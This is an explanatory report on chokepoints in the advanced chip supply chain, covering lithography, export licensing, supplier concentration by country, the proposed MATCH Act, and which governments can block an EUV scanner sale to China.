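# Chokepoints in the Advanced Chip Supply Chain and What Makes Their Control Multilateral

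## How advanced chips are made and how exports are controlled

An advanced chip packs tens of billions of tiny switches (transistors) onto a piece of silicon, and no country can make one alone. The design software, machines, chemicals and factories come from different countries, and some are available from only one or a few firms. Governments with legal power over those firms have used this dependence to restrict exports. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of AI chips and chipmaking machines to China, and in 2023 Japan and the Netherlands added their own restrictions on machines. Export officials have argued for decades over whether one government's control is worth having when other countries sell the same goods. Advanced chips change that argument because a single chip depends on firms that answer to several governments.

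### From design to finished chip

A processor for an AI data centre begins as a description of what the circuit should do. Electronic design automation (EDA) software turns this into a layout of transistors and wires. Nobody could draw such a layout by hand, so a design team without the software has very little to send to a factory. A mask maker then writes the layout, layer by layer, onto photomasks, which are plates carrying the pattern that light will project.

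The masks go to a fab, a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers. A fab can cost billions of dollars and take several years to build, according to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review, and most companies in the industry either design chips or make them.

Work on each layer usually starts with deposition, in which a machine lays a film of insulator, metal or semiconductor over the wafer, in some cases only a few atoms thick. The fab then coats the film with photoresist, a liquid that changes chemically under light, and a lithography machine projects the mask's pattern onto it. A developer washes away the unwanted resist, leaving a patterned protective layer on the wafer. Photoresist is a specialised product. Japanese firms remain a key source of China's supply, according to a policy brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank (FDD (2026)).

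Etching machines, most of which use an electrically charged gas, remove the film wherever the resist has left it bare. Inspection tools scan for defects, and metrology tools measure the width of the lines and how well each layer lines up with the one below. An error of a few nanometres (billionths of a metre) can spoil the wafer, so a fab checks constantly. It repeats the whole cycle dozens of times over a few months to complete a wafer.

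An AI processor also needs data faster than ordinary memory can deliver it, so memory makers thin their chips, stack them and connect them vertically to form high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In the packaging step, a factory cuts up the wafer, mounts the processor and memory stacks side by side on a densely wired base called an interposer, and tests the result.

A country that wanted to build its own chipmaking machines would also have to master the specialised components they contain. Fabs still depend on their toolmakers after the machines are delivered. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, an analysis of the October 2022 rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, describes a constant need for the toolmaker's staff on site to give advice, find faults and make repairs.

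### What counts as advanced

Engineers sort chips into generations, called nodes, with names such as "7 nanometre". The Stanford Emerging Technology Review explains that, for at least a decade, these names have been labels for generations with denser circuits, and no feature on the chip has to be that size. An "advanced node" is one of the more recent generations, but how recent it must be is a matter of choice.

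Because a label is a poor basis for a law, regulators use physical features to define which chips they control. The American rules of October 2022 set the threshold for logic chips (the kind that compute) at the FinFET, a transistor whose channel stands up from the silicon like a fin. According to CSIS, this in practice covers nearly all logic chips at 16 nanometres and below. For memory chips, the rules set thresholds of 18 nanometres for working memory and 128 stacked layers for storage memory.

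Lithography largely determines how far down this scale a fab can go. A standard formula gives the finest pattern that a machine can print in one exposure:

half-pitch = k₁ × λ / NA

Half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next. λ is the wavelength of the light, NA is the numerical aperture (the width of the cone of light that the optics can focus), and k₁ reflects the quality of the process and cannot fall below 0.25. Immersion DUV machines pass deep ultraviolet light of 193 nanometres through a film of water, which raises the numerical aperture to 1.35, so their smallest possible half-pitch is about 36 nanometres. EUV machines, which only ASML of the Netherlands makes, use extreme ultraviolet light of 13.5 nanometres. With a numerical aperture of 0.33, their smallest possible half-pitch is about 10 nanometres, though working fabs print somewhat larger ones.

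A ban on EUV alone is not enough to block advanced chipmaking, because a fab can split one dense layer between two or more masks and expose the wafer several times. This technique, known as multi-patterning, produces a finer pattern, but each extra exposure adds cost and another chance of misalignment. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* describes ASML's NXT:2000i immersion machine as capable of making chips at 14 nanometres and below, and reports that multi-patterning could extend this to 7 nanometres or lower. If a government withholds EUV but allows sales of immersion DUV, its target still has a slower and more expensive way to make some advanced chips, so much of the diplomacy concerns the older machine.

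### Licences, buyers and borders

An export licence is a government's permission to send a particular good, or the know-how behind it, to a particular buyer abroad. The seller applies, and officials consider the item, the buyer and the intended use. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues licences for goods with both civilian and military uses. Other supplier governments, meaning those with legal power over a firm that makes an essential item, run their own licensing systems.

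The effect of a licence requirement depends on how officials treat applications. For the AI chips in the October 2022 rules, they announced a presumption of denial, meaning they refuse a licence unless there is a special reason to approve it. CSIS concluded that the requirement was effectively a ban. By contrast, BIS put the Chinese chipmaker SMIC on a restricted list in 2020 but with a permissive licensing policy, and continued to grant licences for chipmaking equipment, according to *Selling the Forges of the Future*, the House Select Committee on the CCP's investigation of toolmakers' sales to China. Two governments with identical lists can therefore run very different controls, and comparing them requires the record of approvals as well as the text of the rules.

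Controls also differ in whom they cover. An end-user control applies only to named buyers or plants. The main American example is the Entity List, which lists foreign firms and organisations to which certain exports need a licence. A countrywide control requires a licence for every buyer in a country. When the House Select Committee on the CCP investigated, it found that advanced DUV machines were under end-user controls, so suppliers could not sell them to certain Chinese chipmakers but could sell them to the rest of China.

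Restricting sales to named buyers leaves ordinary trade alone, but its record is weak. In 2015 the United States stopped Intel from selling high-end processors to a Chinese military university that built supercomputers, but CSIS reports that the university kept getting them through shell companies. A listed firm can also transfer business to an unlisted one. Huawei sold its Honor phone business to a government-backed Chinese consortium in November 2020 and reportedly moved research teams and technology across with it. *U.S. Export Controls and China* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) recounts that BIS did not list Honor, which could then resume dealings with American suppliers.

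Such cases explain the move towards countrywide rules. The October 2022 controls on AI chips covered every data centre in China, including those of American companies, and in 2024 BIS added countrywide controls on HBM. The House committee wants countrywide controls on chipmaking tools as well. Its investigators found that Chinese chipmakers had legally bought $38 billion of equipment from five leading toolmakers in 2024, 66% more than in 2022, according to ARY News' *US lawmakers call for broader ban on chipmaking tool sales to China*. A countrywide rule also applies to buyers with no military connection, and the toolmakers lose those sales.

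Most export law covers only what leaves the country. Japan's, for instance, covers goods and technology leaving Japan, according to a guide for exporters by the Japanese company Timewell. The United States also applies its rules to some goods that foreign firms make and ship abroad, a practice known as extraterritorial control. Under the foreign direct product rule, which BIS's *Reexports and Offshore Transactions* sets out in full, it claims jurisdiction over a foreign-made item that is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or that comes from a plant whose essential equipment is itself such a direct product. Under the de minimis rule, it may control foreign-made products in which controlled US content exceeds a set percentage of the value, according to CISA's *De minimis Regulation*.

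### The idea of a chokepoint

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman 2019) is the best-known account of how commercial dependence becomes state power. It argues that as a network of trade or communication grows, newcomers tend to connect to the points that already have the most connections, because doing so is cheaper or more useful. A few hubs end up carrying most of the traffic. Companies build these hubs for efficiency and profit, but a state with legal authority over a hub can use it to coerce others if its own laws and institutions allow it.

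A state with power over a hub can use it in two ways. It can cut an adversary off from the hub, which is called the chokepoint effect. It can also watch what passes through, which is called the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building where a few people could observe everyone else. A state may be able to do one without the other. Farrell and Newman found that the United States and its allies could do both with SWIFT, the Belgian-based system through which banks send each other payment instructions, as long as they agreed. The United States could watch internet traffic without anyone's consent, but it had no domestic institutions for cutting other countries off.

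Both effects also occur in the chip supply chain. Refusing a licence for a lithography machine is the obvious way to cut off a buyer. Watching gets less attention, but governments learn from licence applications which plants are buying which tools, and an engineer who repairs a machine may learn what the plant is making with it.

The theory needs care when applied to chipmaking machines. Its two detailed cases are flows that pass through a hub every day, so a state can interrupt them at any moment. A chipmaking machine crosses the border once and may then run for years. Refusing the next sale doesn't affect machines already sold, except where they still need the maker's parts and engineers. Scholars also disagree about how long such power lasts. The political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye expected lopsided networks to even out as others filled the gaps. Farrell and Newman reply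 that hubs reinforce themselves in the short to medium term, though they also note that Germany responded to Britain's control of undersea telegraph cables by trying to develop wireless.

In the chip supply chain, a chokepoint is a step, tool or material that the product cannot do without and that so few suppliers provide that the governments with authority over them can cut others off. CSIS counted four in the October 2022 policy (AI chip designs, design software, chipmaking equipment and the components of that equipment) and stressed American dominance in all of them. The historian Chris Miller put more emphasis on how the chain is spread across regions. In a talk summarised in *AI Supply Chains* (2026), from the Japanese government research institute RIETI, he said that design tools, wafers, equipment and manufacturing each cluster in different places and that no region has the whole chain.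 Farrell and Newman's original theory holds that states may have to work together to exploit hubs that lie in two or more jurisdictions, and this condition applies if Miller's description is the better one.

### Two meanings of "multilateral"

A control is unilateral when one government alone decides on it, changes it and lifts it. Its main attraction is speed, because the government has no partners to consult before imposing or lifting it. In 2025, for example, BIS told the makers of chip design software that they needed licences for sales to China. It withdrew the requirement in July, after China had agreed to resume licensing exports of rare earth magnets to American firms, the Congressional Research Service reports.

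The standard objection to unilateral export controls is that buyers go elsewhere. Eric Hirschhorn, a former US export control official, compared them to "damming half the river", a remark that CSIS's *Wa, Wa, Wassenaar!* quotes with approval. In *Export Controls—International Coordination*, a study for the US Congress, Casey (2023) gives two reasons to coordinate: the target finds fewer alternative sources, and a country's own exporters do not lose business to foreign rivals. But Casey adds that even a partial control may reduce supply and so raise the price the target pays.

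Plurilateral control is a restriction that a small group of governments coordinates without a body open to all states. In an August 2020 commentary, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recommended new plurilateral agreements on technology for China, CNAS (2020). In everyday English, "multilateral" means that more than two parties take part, but Casey explains that specialists increasingly reserve the word for arrangements that any state may join if it accepts the conditions. By that standard, CoCom, the Cold War committee through which NATO members and other allies restricted exports to the Soviet bloc, was plurilateral, even though its full name included the word "Multilateral". The Wassenaar Arrangement, which dozens of countries set up in 1996 to coordinate controls on arms and dual-use goods, is multilateral, and Russia is a member.

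However, a chokepoint should be judged by what each government can still do alone, rather than by openness. Wassenaar has many members, but compliance is voluntary, and CSIS's *Toward a New Multilateral Export Control Regime* observes that members cannot use it to make one another comply. People who call a control "genuinely multilateral" may mean either of two things about what each government can still do alone.

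On the weak reading, control is multilateral when several governments apply the same restriction. For example, according to CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, the United States expanded its controls on chipmaking equipment and other technologies on September 6, 2024, the Netherlands expanded its own equipment controls on September 7, and Japan expanded its semiconductor controls on September 8. Parallel action like this can close off alternative suppliers while leaving each government free to set its own rules. But it is hard to make the restrictions match. The House investigators found that American, Japanese and Dutch rules differed enough that non-American toolmakers could sell to some Chinese firms that American toolmakers could not.

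On the strong reading, each government has real legal power over the item, they decide under agreed rules, and none can tighten or loosen the control alone. The unqualified term "multilateral control" is best kept for this arrangement. No existing law guarantees it, and Casey notes that all coordination to date has been informal, without legally binding commitments. In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200, then its second-best AI chip, to China in return for a payment to the US government (Congressional Research Service, *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips*, 2026). The H200 is made in Taiwan, and under a strong arrangement that included Taiwan, Washington would have needed Taiwan's agreement to allow the sales. Washington would also have given up some bargaining power, and a reluctant partner could have blocked a change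 that everyone else wanted.

Tightening and loosening export controls need separate checks, because a government may be able to do one alone but not the other. Suppose two countries make competing versions of the same machine. If one relaxes its rules, buyers go there and the control fails, whatever the other does. If instead each country makes a different part that the machine needs, either government can stop every sale by withholding its part, but neither can reopen sales alone. This dependence guards against one government loosening controls too early, but not against one stopping sales without consulting the other. To prevent that, the governments need to agree to keep supplying parts until they jointly decide to stop.

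Building such a control involves a series of tasks, from finding the steps that few countries control to estimating how long the control will last. Each task tests an arrangement against both the weak and the strong reading, and an arrangement can pass only the weak one.

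## Finding the steps that few countries control

Producing an advanced chip takes more than 1,000 steps, according to *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan, 2021), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). A government can't usefully control them all, so it has to pick out the few that are chokepoints. A general definition of a chokepoint isn't enough for an official to settle a doubtful case, such as a machine that a Chinese firm has begun to sell in small numbers.

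In doubtful cases, whether a step is a chokepoint depends on how few suppliers there are, whether a substitute exists, how much time and money a new source would need, and whether the buyer can stockpile in advance.

### Four tests for a chokepoint

Concentration of supply is the easiest of these to measure. Economists use the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which adds up the squares of the suppliers' market shares:

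HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Each s is one firm's market share in per cent, so a monopoly scores 10,000 and a market of four equal firms scores 2,500. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculated the index for each layer of the AI industry. Cloud computing scores 1,410, HBM 4,174 (about 2.4 equal-sized firms), advanced packaging 8,100 and leading-edge lithography 10,000.

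A monopoly gives little power if the buyer can do without the product. The substitute may be another firm's version of the same tool, or a different method with a similar result, as multi-patterning on immersion DUV machines is for some chips that would otherwise need EUV. Khan roughly estimated the cost of falling back on older methods. If controls blocked only chips at 5 nanometres and below, the best chips China could still make would cost less than twice as much as 5-nanometre chips for the same computing work. Blocking chips at 16 nanometres and below would raise that to about five times as much, and blocking chips at 28 nanometres and below would raise it to about thirteen times. These figures are from 2021, and the leading edge has moved since, but they show that the test needs a stated goal, because a machine can be irreplaceable for making the newest chips and merely convenient for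 making those a generation or two older.

The time and money needed to build a rival source are harder to judge, partly because prototypes attract so much attention. Khan noted that it can take years to turn a lithography prototype into a commercial machine with low costs, few errors and enough wafers per hour. China's main lithography company, Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), was then planning an immersion machine with less than a third of the throughput of leading models. Once a tool works, fabs must also qualify it by showing that it reliably makes good chips on a real production line. TrendForce's *China Semicon Equipment* identifies the lack of close feedback between Chinese toolmakers and fabs as the critical barrier to qualification at advanced nodes. Qualification can make even cheap inputs hard to replace. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic,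 Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, observes that a low-cost chemical can hold up production if it has to be exceptionally pure and customers take a long time to approve it.

Stockpiling depends on how long the item lasts. A lithography machine can run for years, so a buyer who expects a ban can order early. China took 70% of the immersion DUV systems that ASML sold in 2024, up from 26% in 2022, according to AFP's *US report says European giant, others sell to Chinese military-linked companies* (2025). IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that more than 300 DUV machines were thought to be running in Chinese fabs by October 2026. A ban on new sales now would come after much of the buying. Fabs use up photoresist, which Khan compares to printer ink, so cutting it off would hurt existing fabs sooner than cutting off new machines would.

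### Why market share misleads

Officials and journalists most often quote market share, but a share of the wrong market can hide a chokepoint. The European Union has 18% of the world market for chipmaking equipment, compared with 47% for the United States and 26% for Japan, according to Evertiq's *Global semiconductor supply chain remains concentrated exposing bottlenecks* (2025). Europe's share is the smallest of the three, but it includes every EUV machine on the market.

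It is also a mistake to read too much into a large total. In *Taiwan at the Core*, Tung (2026) gives Taiwan over 78% of the global foundry market, the business of making chips to other companies' designs. That figure covers chips of every generation, including many that other countries also make, so it doesn't measure how much AI companies depend on Taiwan. According to OECD work cited in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026), aggregate shares can understate dependence on particular inputs that are hard to replace.

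Akimitsu's remedy is to draw each market around a single production step with few or no ready substitutes, so that a high score reflects a real bottleneck. This works well for EUV but less well as a general rule, because a high market share doesn't show that substitutes are scarce, and someone still has to establish that. In the data Lin uses in *Beyond TSMC and EUV*, Japan had 88% of the market for wafer handlers. But these are relatively simple machines, and firms in the United States, South Korea, Taiwan, France and China also made them. If Japan stopped selling, those firms could probably expand production.

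Market share also lags behind what firms can do. Chinese companies' share of the market for chemical mechanical planarisation (CMP) tools, which polish wafers flat between layers, rose from 1.5% in 2022 to almost 11% in 2023. CSET, which compiled these figures, calls market share a lagging indicator and warns against using it to judge a company's technical capabilities. Its data come from revenues that firms report themselves, and leave out tools that a conglomerate builds only for its own use.

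Sources can disagree even about a supplier's nationality. Mattson Technology is based in the United States, but a Beijing investment company bought it in 2016. Lin lists it among American suppliers of rapid thermal processing tools, while CSET counts its sales of dry stripping tools, which remove leftover photoresist, towards China's share. Both choices are defensible, because ownership gives some indication of whose interests the firm serves, but location is a better guide to whose export law it must obey.

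The size of a product's market also does not show how much a fab depends on that product. Dry stripping tools, which remove resist, brought in about $300 million worldwide in 2024, against $18.5 billion for dry etching tools, but a production line needs both. Akimitsu similarly argues that the danger is losing the supply of these inputs, since most are such a small part of the final cost that a price rise barely matters.

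### The map by step, firm and country

The table below assigns each firm to the country of its headquarters, or to its owner's country if that is different. It lists a step under "one country" if firms from a single country supply about 90% or more, and under "two or three" if firms from two or three countries, none of them China, lead the supply. In the remaining steps, the suppliers come from more countries or Chinese firms have a noticeable share.

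The evidence varies in date and precision. Akimitsu's figures are from 2026 and Evertiq's from 2025, while CSET's tool shares cover 2024. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, describe TSMC's share of advanced logic only as almost all. Lin's figures for immersion DUV, coating tools and masks date from about 2021, so they are a rough guide. Marciniak names the leading makers of photoresist, wafers and inspection tools without giving shares. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* reports that nobody has confirmed that SMEE's immersion scanner is being used in production. Ma (2026), in *External challenges catalyzing semiconductor supply chain self-sufficiency*, a China Daily article, reports "significant progress" in China's potential to produce photoresist. That claim relies on sources at Chinese chipmakers and gives little indication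 of volume.

| Held by | Step | Main firms | Approximate share | Nearest Chinese supplier | Source and date of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One country | EUV lithography | ASML (Netherlands) | 100% | None on the market | Akimitsu, 2026 |
| One country | Coating and developing, for EUV and DUV | Tokyo Electron, Screen (Japan) | 96% | Kingsemi, with less advanced tools | Lin, about 2021 |
| One country | Advanced logic fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan); also Samsung (South Korea), Intel (US) | TSMC almost all | SMIC, with 7-nanometre lines | Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026 |
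| One country | Advanced packaging for AI chips | TSMC (Taiwan) | Close to 90% | JCET, not at comparable scale | Akimitsu, 2026 |
| One country | Immersion DUV lithography | ASML (Netherlands); also Nikon (Japan) | ASML 91%, Nikon 9% | SMEE, unconfirmed in production | Lin, about 2021; Tom's Hardware, 2026 |
| Two or three | High-bandwidth memory | SK hynix, Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | Essentially all | CXMT | Akimitsu, 2026 |
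| Two or three | Design software | Synopsys, Cadence (US), Siemens EDA (German-owned) | US 68%, EU 25%, including reusable chip designs | Empyrean | Evertiq, 2025 |
| Two or three | Mask making | Mask makers in Japan, the US and Taiwan; mask-writing machines from JEOL and NuFlare (Japan) and Mycronic (Sweden) | Advanced masks: Japan 53%, US 40%, Taiwan 7% | None with a recorded share of advanced masks | Lin, about 2021 |
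| Two or three | Photoresist | JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Shin-Etsu (Japan); also US and South Korean firms | Japanese firms prominent | Domestic makers reporting progress | Marciniak, 2026; Khan, 2021; Ma, 2026 |
| Many | Dry etching | Lam Research, Applied Materials (US), Tokyo Electron, Hitachi (Japan) | US 59%, Japan 29%, China 11% | AMEC and NAURA, about 5% each | CSET, 2024 |
| Many | Deposition | Applied Materials, Lam Research (US), Tokyo Electron, Kokusai (Japan) | US 61%, Japan 15%, Netherlands 11%, China 7% | NAURA, Piotech, AMEC | CSET, 2024 |
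| Many | Inspection and metrology | KLA, Applied Materials (US); others in Japan, Europe, Israel and South Korea | Varies by type of tool | Skyverse | Marciniak, 2026; Khan, 2021 |
| Many | Silicon wafers | Shin-Etsu, SUMCO (Japan); others in Taiwan, Germany and South Korea | Japanese firms prominent | National Silicon Industry Group | Marciniak, 2026 |

The steps held by a single country belong to the Netherlands, Japan and Taiwan, and none belongs to the United States. This is hard to square with the American dominance described in CSIS's account of the October 2022 rules, though it doesn't refute it. American firms lead in design software, etching and deposition, and their lead looks much larger in narrower categories. In 2024 they had 86% of the market for physical vapour deposition, one way of laying metal films, and 78% for chemical vapour deposition. American companies also supply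 parts for other countries' machines, which gives Washington influence that a table of finished tools doesn't capture.

Whether design software counts as an American chokepoint or a shared one depends partly on what the market includes and which country each firm is assigned to. Lin puts American firms' share of the market at 96%, while Evertiq puts the United States' share at 68%. Evertiq's category includes reusable chip designs, a business in which Britain's Arm is a leader, and the two sources may also classify German-owned Siemens EDA differently. Lin also points out that software is easier to transfer than a machine, so controlling it may be difficult over the long term, whoever sells it.

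### EUV scanners and etching tools

EUV lithography is the clearest example of a step that few countries control. Mass production of the most advanced logic chips requires ASML's machines, and a competitor would have to reproduce a bus-sized machine that cost about $150 million in the generation Lin describes. Khan estimated in 2021 that China would need at least a decade to develop a commercial EUV machine and might never manage it. CSET found that in 2024 China's SMEE had only 4% of the market for i-line lithography, a much older technology used for legacy chips. China also could not stockpile EUV machines, because the Dutch government stopped ASML's first sale of one to the country in 2019.

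EUV therefore passes all four tests if the goal is to prevent mass production of the newest chips. Stopping China from making any useful AI chip would also require controlling immersion DUV, because fabs can use it as a substitute. IO+ reports that Huawei gets its Ascend AI processors from fabs that use multi-patterning on DUV machines. Immersion DUV has a small second supplier in Japan, and hundreds of machines are already in place.

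Dry etching looks concentrated too. If each country is treated as a single firm, the 2024 shares give an index of about 4,400, well above the American threshold. But one of the three countries is China, and its 11% share of world sales understates its position at home. By a rough estimate, Chinese firms supply about a quarter of the etching tools that China buys. This assumes that they sell only in China and that foreign etching firms make 39% of their sales there, the proportion AFP reports for the five leading toolmakers across all their products. Yole Group's *China's semiconductor equipment localization enters a new growth phase* puts domestic firms' share of all chipmaking equipment in China at a similar 23.2% in 2025.

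Analysts disagree about how good the Chinese tools are. Lin notes that AMEC's etchers already worked on TSMC's 7- and 5-nanometre lines, but not on the finest features. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* rates Chinese etching and deposition tools at or near the frontier that advanced chips require, but doubts that their makers could match foreign throughput or quickly replace whole fleets of Japanese machines. TrendForce is more cautious, describing early tools that are capable of 7-nanometre work but have yet to pass qualification. Whichever assessment is right, a ban on foreign etching tools would slow Chinese fabs and raise their costs, but it would also give AMEC and NAURA the customers they need to improve.

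So etching tools as a whole are not a chokepoint, but some kinds may still be. Khan's candidates included atomic layer etching tools, which remove material in extremely thin layers and came from suppliers in the United States, Japan and Britain. Deposition tools also differ by kind. Chinese firms had over 10% of physical vapour deposition in 2024 but less than 1% of atomic layer deposition, the most advanced kind. A useful control list has to be this specific, even though that makes the rules longer and licensing more complicated.

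There is still a case for controlling more than the clearest chokepoint. Khan argued that a ban on lithography tools alone would be simple, since fabs that cannot buy the scanners have no reason to buy the machines that go with them. But it would let China concentrate its subsidies on one problem. Replacing several kinds of tool at once would be much harder, so controls on the weaker steps are a form of insurance. This argument depends on those tools being hard to replace, so it is stronger for atomic layer deposition than for ordinary etching.

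### The definition in the MATCH Act

American lawmakers have tried to write a test for chokepoints into law through the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, which would press allied governments to match American controls on chipmaking equipment. The bill was not yet law in late November 2026, when its sponsors were trying to add it to the annual defence bill and the Dutch government was trying to block it, according to Zhang (2026), in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*.

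The April version, the US House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), defines "key chokepoint" equipment in two parts. Under the first, a machine or component qualifies if American export rules cover it or could be made to, and if officials find that "no country of concern produces [it] in high volume and with capabilities comparable to" the global market leader's product. Countries of concern are China, Iran, North Korea, Russia and certain others that the Secretary of State may designate. The second part lists equipment that qualifies whatever officials find. It includes equipment under named entries in the American control list, and items for which the United States or an allied supplier already requires a license, with a presumption of denial, for every buyer in a country of concern.

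The test has several strengths. It is based on what a rival can make, so it avoids most of the problems with market share. It also excludes prototypes, so SMEE's immersion scanner would count against a control only if the company could build it in quantity and to something like ASML's standard. Besides finished machines, officials must consider parts such as light sources, optics and electrostatic chucks, which hold the wafer in place. If they leave one of these candidates off the list, they must explain their method and certify that the government has no information suggesting the item qualifies. That requirement will tend to make the list longer.

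But the bill leaves officials to decide what "high volume" and "comparable" mean. If a Chinese etcher makes acceptable chips but handles fewer wafers per hour, officials could reasonably disagree about whether it is comparable. A volume threshold can also miss the military problem that the bill is meant to address, because a Chinese tool could be too slow for a commercial fab but good enough for a weapons programme. Khan recommended controls on slower kinds of lithography because military chips may need only low-volume production.

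The larger gap is that the test covers only rivals in countries of concern. It doesn't depend on how many other countries make the tool, or whether a fab could do without it. A simple machine available from ten countries would pass as long as China did not make a good one. Any of those ten would then count as an "allied supplier country" under the bill, even if it has no alliance with the United States. Singapore, for example, had 98% of the market for integrated assembly tools in Lin's data, so it would get that label if officials listed those tools. The definition also doesn't take stockpiles into account, and it excludes photoresist, design software and HBM because it covers only manufacturing equipment and its components.

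The minimum list creates the opposite risk because it keeps named types of equipment under control even if a Chinese company starts making equally good ones. At that point, the ban mainly deprives foreign firms of sales. Lawmakers did reconsider one type of tool, cryogenic etching systems, which etch deep, narrow holes at very low temperatures. CNAS (2026) described these systems as critical machinery that the original bill would restrict. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmakers amend new restrictions on Chinese chipmakers* reports that a revised version dropped the countrywide ban on them after the provision had caused concern across the equipment industry.

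In June the bill's House sponsor proposed different wording for the defence bill in the US House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). It compares Chinese tools with products sold by American and allied suppliers, without saying which product sets the standard. If a Chinese etcher matched a second-tier Japanese machine but not the best American one, the April wording would still make etching a chokepoint, while the June wording would not settle the question. The June wording also no longer automatically includes whatever the allies already restrict. It requires American officials to consult partners and allies when they identify chokepoints, which the April review did not, but Washington would still decide alone which Dutch and Japanese machines belong on the list.

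## Tracing which governments can stop a sale

An EUV scanner counts as a Dutch product because ASML assembles and sells it. But according to ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025, the company's 5,100 suppliers provide about 80% of the materials in its machines. A government can stop a sale to China only if nobody can build or use the scanner without what its country provides, and if its law allows it to refuse the export in question. Germany meets the first condition because the sole supplier of the mirrors is based there, but it has little legal say over where the finished machine goes.

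### An EUV scanner, country by country

The Dutch government has the clearest power to stop a sale. ASML assembles the vast majority of its lithography machines in Veldhoven and usually ships new ones straight from the Netherlands to the customer, according to its tax report for 2025. A machine bound for China therefore needs a Dutch export licence. EUV machines are on the Wassenaar Arrangement's control list because they use light with a wavelength shorter than 193 nanometres. Members must run a licensing system for everything on the list. However, according to the founding documents quoted in CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal Are Hiding in Plain*, each decision is the "sole responsibility" of the member, so under Wassenaar the Dutch government can approve or refuse a sale without asking anyone else.

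A government needs another legal basis to control goods outside the list. Immersion DUV machines use light of exactly 193 nanometres, so the list did not cover them in early 2023. CSIS then expected the Dutch to use Article 4 of the EU's export regulation, which covers goods that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The Dutch rule of June 2023 relied on Article 9 instead. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export* explains that this article lets a member state control unlisted goods for reasons of public security. Neither article would let a government refuse a sale only to protect an industry.

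German companies supply the laser and the optics. In the scanner's light source, a Trumpf laser hits droplets of molten tin 60,000 times a second in the newest models, making them emit EUV light. Almost every material absorbs this light, including glass, so the scanner steers it with mirrors, which Zeiss builds from more than 100 layers, according to ASML's *Our business strategy*. Carl Zeiss SMT is ASML's only source of optics, and ASML expects that it would effectively have to stop doing business if Zeiss ended the relationship. ASML also depends on both German companies to raise its output, according to Heise's *Lithography systems*.

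But Zeiss sends its mirrors to ASML in Veldhoven, and goods mostly move freely within the EU. Under Article 11 of the EU's *Dual-use Regulation 2021/821* (2021), a member state can require a licence for ordinary dual-use goods going to another member only if the exporter or the authorities know that the goods will leave the EU, a direct export would also need a licence, and nobody will process the goods on the way. The last condition isn't met, because ASML builds the mirrors into a scanner. German parts don't bring the finished machine under German law either. In *Vragen van de leden Weverling en Wiersma* (2020), the Dutch trade minister, Kaag, told parliament that no EU member state had an equivalent of the American de minimis rule. Germany can refuse to let spare optics go directly to China, but it has no ordinary licensing power over a new scanner. It could try to use the national-security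 exceptions in the EU treaties, but would risk a dispute with the Netherlands and with German companies.

In the United States, ASML has factories in Wilton, Connecticut, and in San Diego, where its subsidiary Cymer works on light sources. One source told Nikkei that a fifth of ASML's components came from the Connecticut plant (*ASML chip tool delivery to China delayed amid US ire*, Nikkei Asian Review, 2019). The US government can control the export of these parts to Veldhoven, but blocking them would delay scanners for every customer, including Intel. To stop only one Chinese order, it needs authority over the finished machine.

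Japan mostly supplies the photoresist and the coating and developing machines that a fab uses alongside the scanner. Its government cannot stop a scanner from leaving Veldhoven, but by withholding these supplies it can make the scanner useless to a buyer with no other source. It also has the legal power to do so, and in 2023 it used a 1949 foreign trade law to require licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment.

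Japan's experience also shows how a government can lose the power to stop a sale. In July 2019 it began requiring individual licences for exports of hydrogen fluoride and other chipmaking chemicals to South Korea. Japanese firms moved production to their South Korean subsidiaries, where the Japanese rules did not apply, according to a World Bank analysis that CSIS cites. Moving the assembly of EUV scanners would be far harder. Still, ASML's tax department spent part of 2025 preparing for changes in where the company makes and assembles its systems, so anyone relying on Dutch law should periodically check that the scanners still leave from the Netherlands. ASML also has factories in South Korea and Taiwan. Those factories would give the two governments the power to stop EUV sales only if ASML could not make the same modules elsewhere.

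### Essential parts and substitutes

One refusal is enough to block a sale when each country makes an essential part, but every government must refuse when the countries make competing machines. Let n be the number of governments and p the probability that each refuses, and assume for now that they decide independently. The probability that the sale fails is then:

Every part essential: 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

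Suppliers are substitutes: pⁿ

If three governments each refuse nine times out of ten, the first formula gives 1 − 0.1³ = 0.999, so one sale in a thousand goes through when they control essential parts. The second gives 0.9³ = 0.729, so more than one in four goes through when they control substitutes. To block 99.9% of sales with substitutes, each government would have to refuse about 99.97% of the time. With essential parts, each would need to refuse only about 35% of the time to block 73% of sales.

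Adding a fourth government raises the probability of stopping the sale to 0.9999 if it controls another essential part, but lowers it to about 0.656 if its supplier sells another substitute. The lower figure is not a reason to leave that government out of the talks, because its supplier exists whether or not it joins, and if it never refuses, the buyer can always get the machine there.

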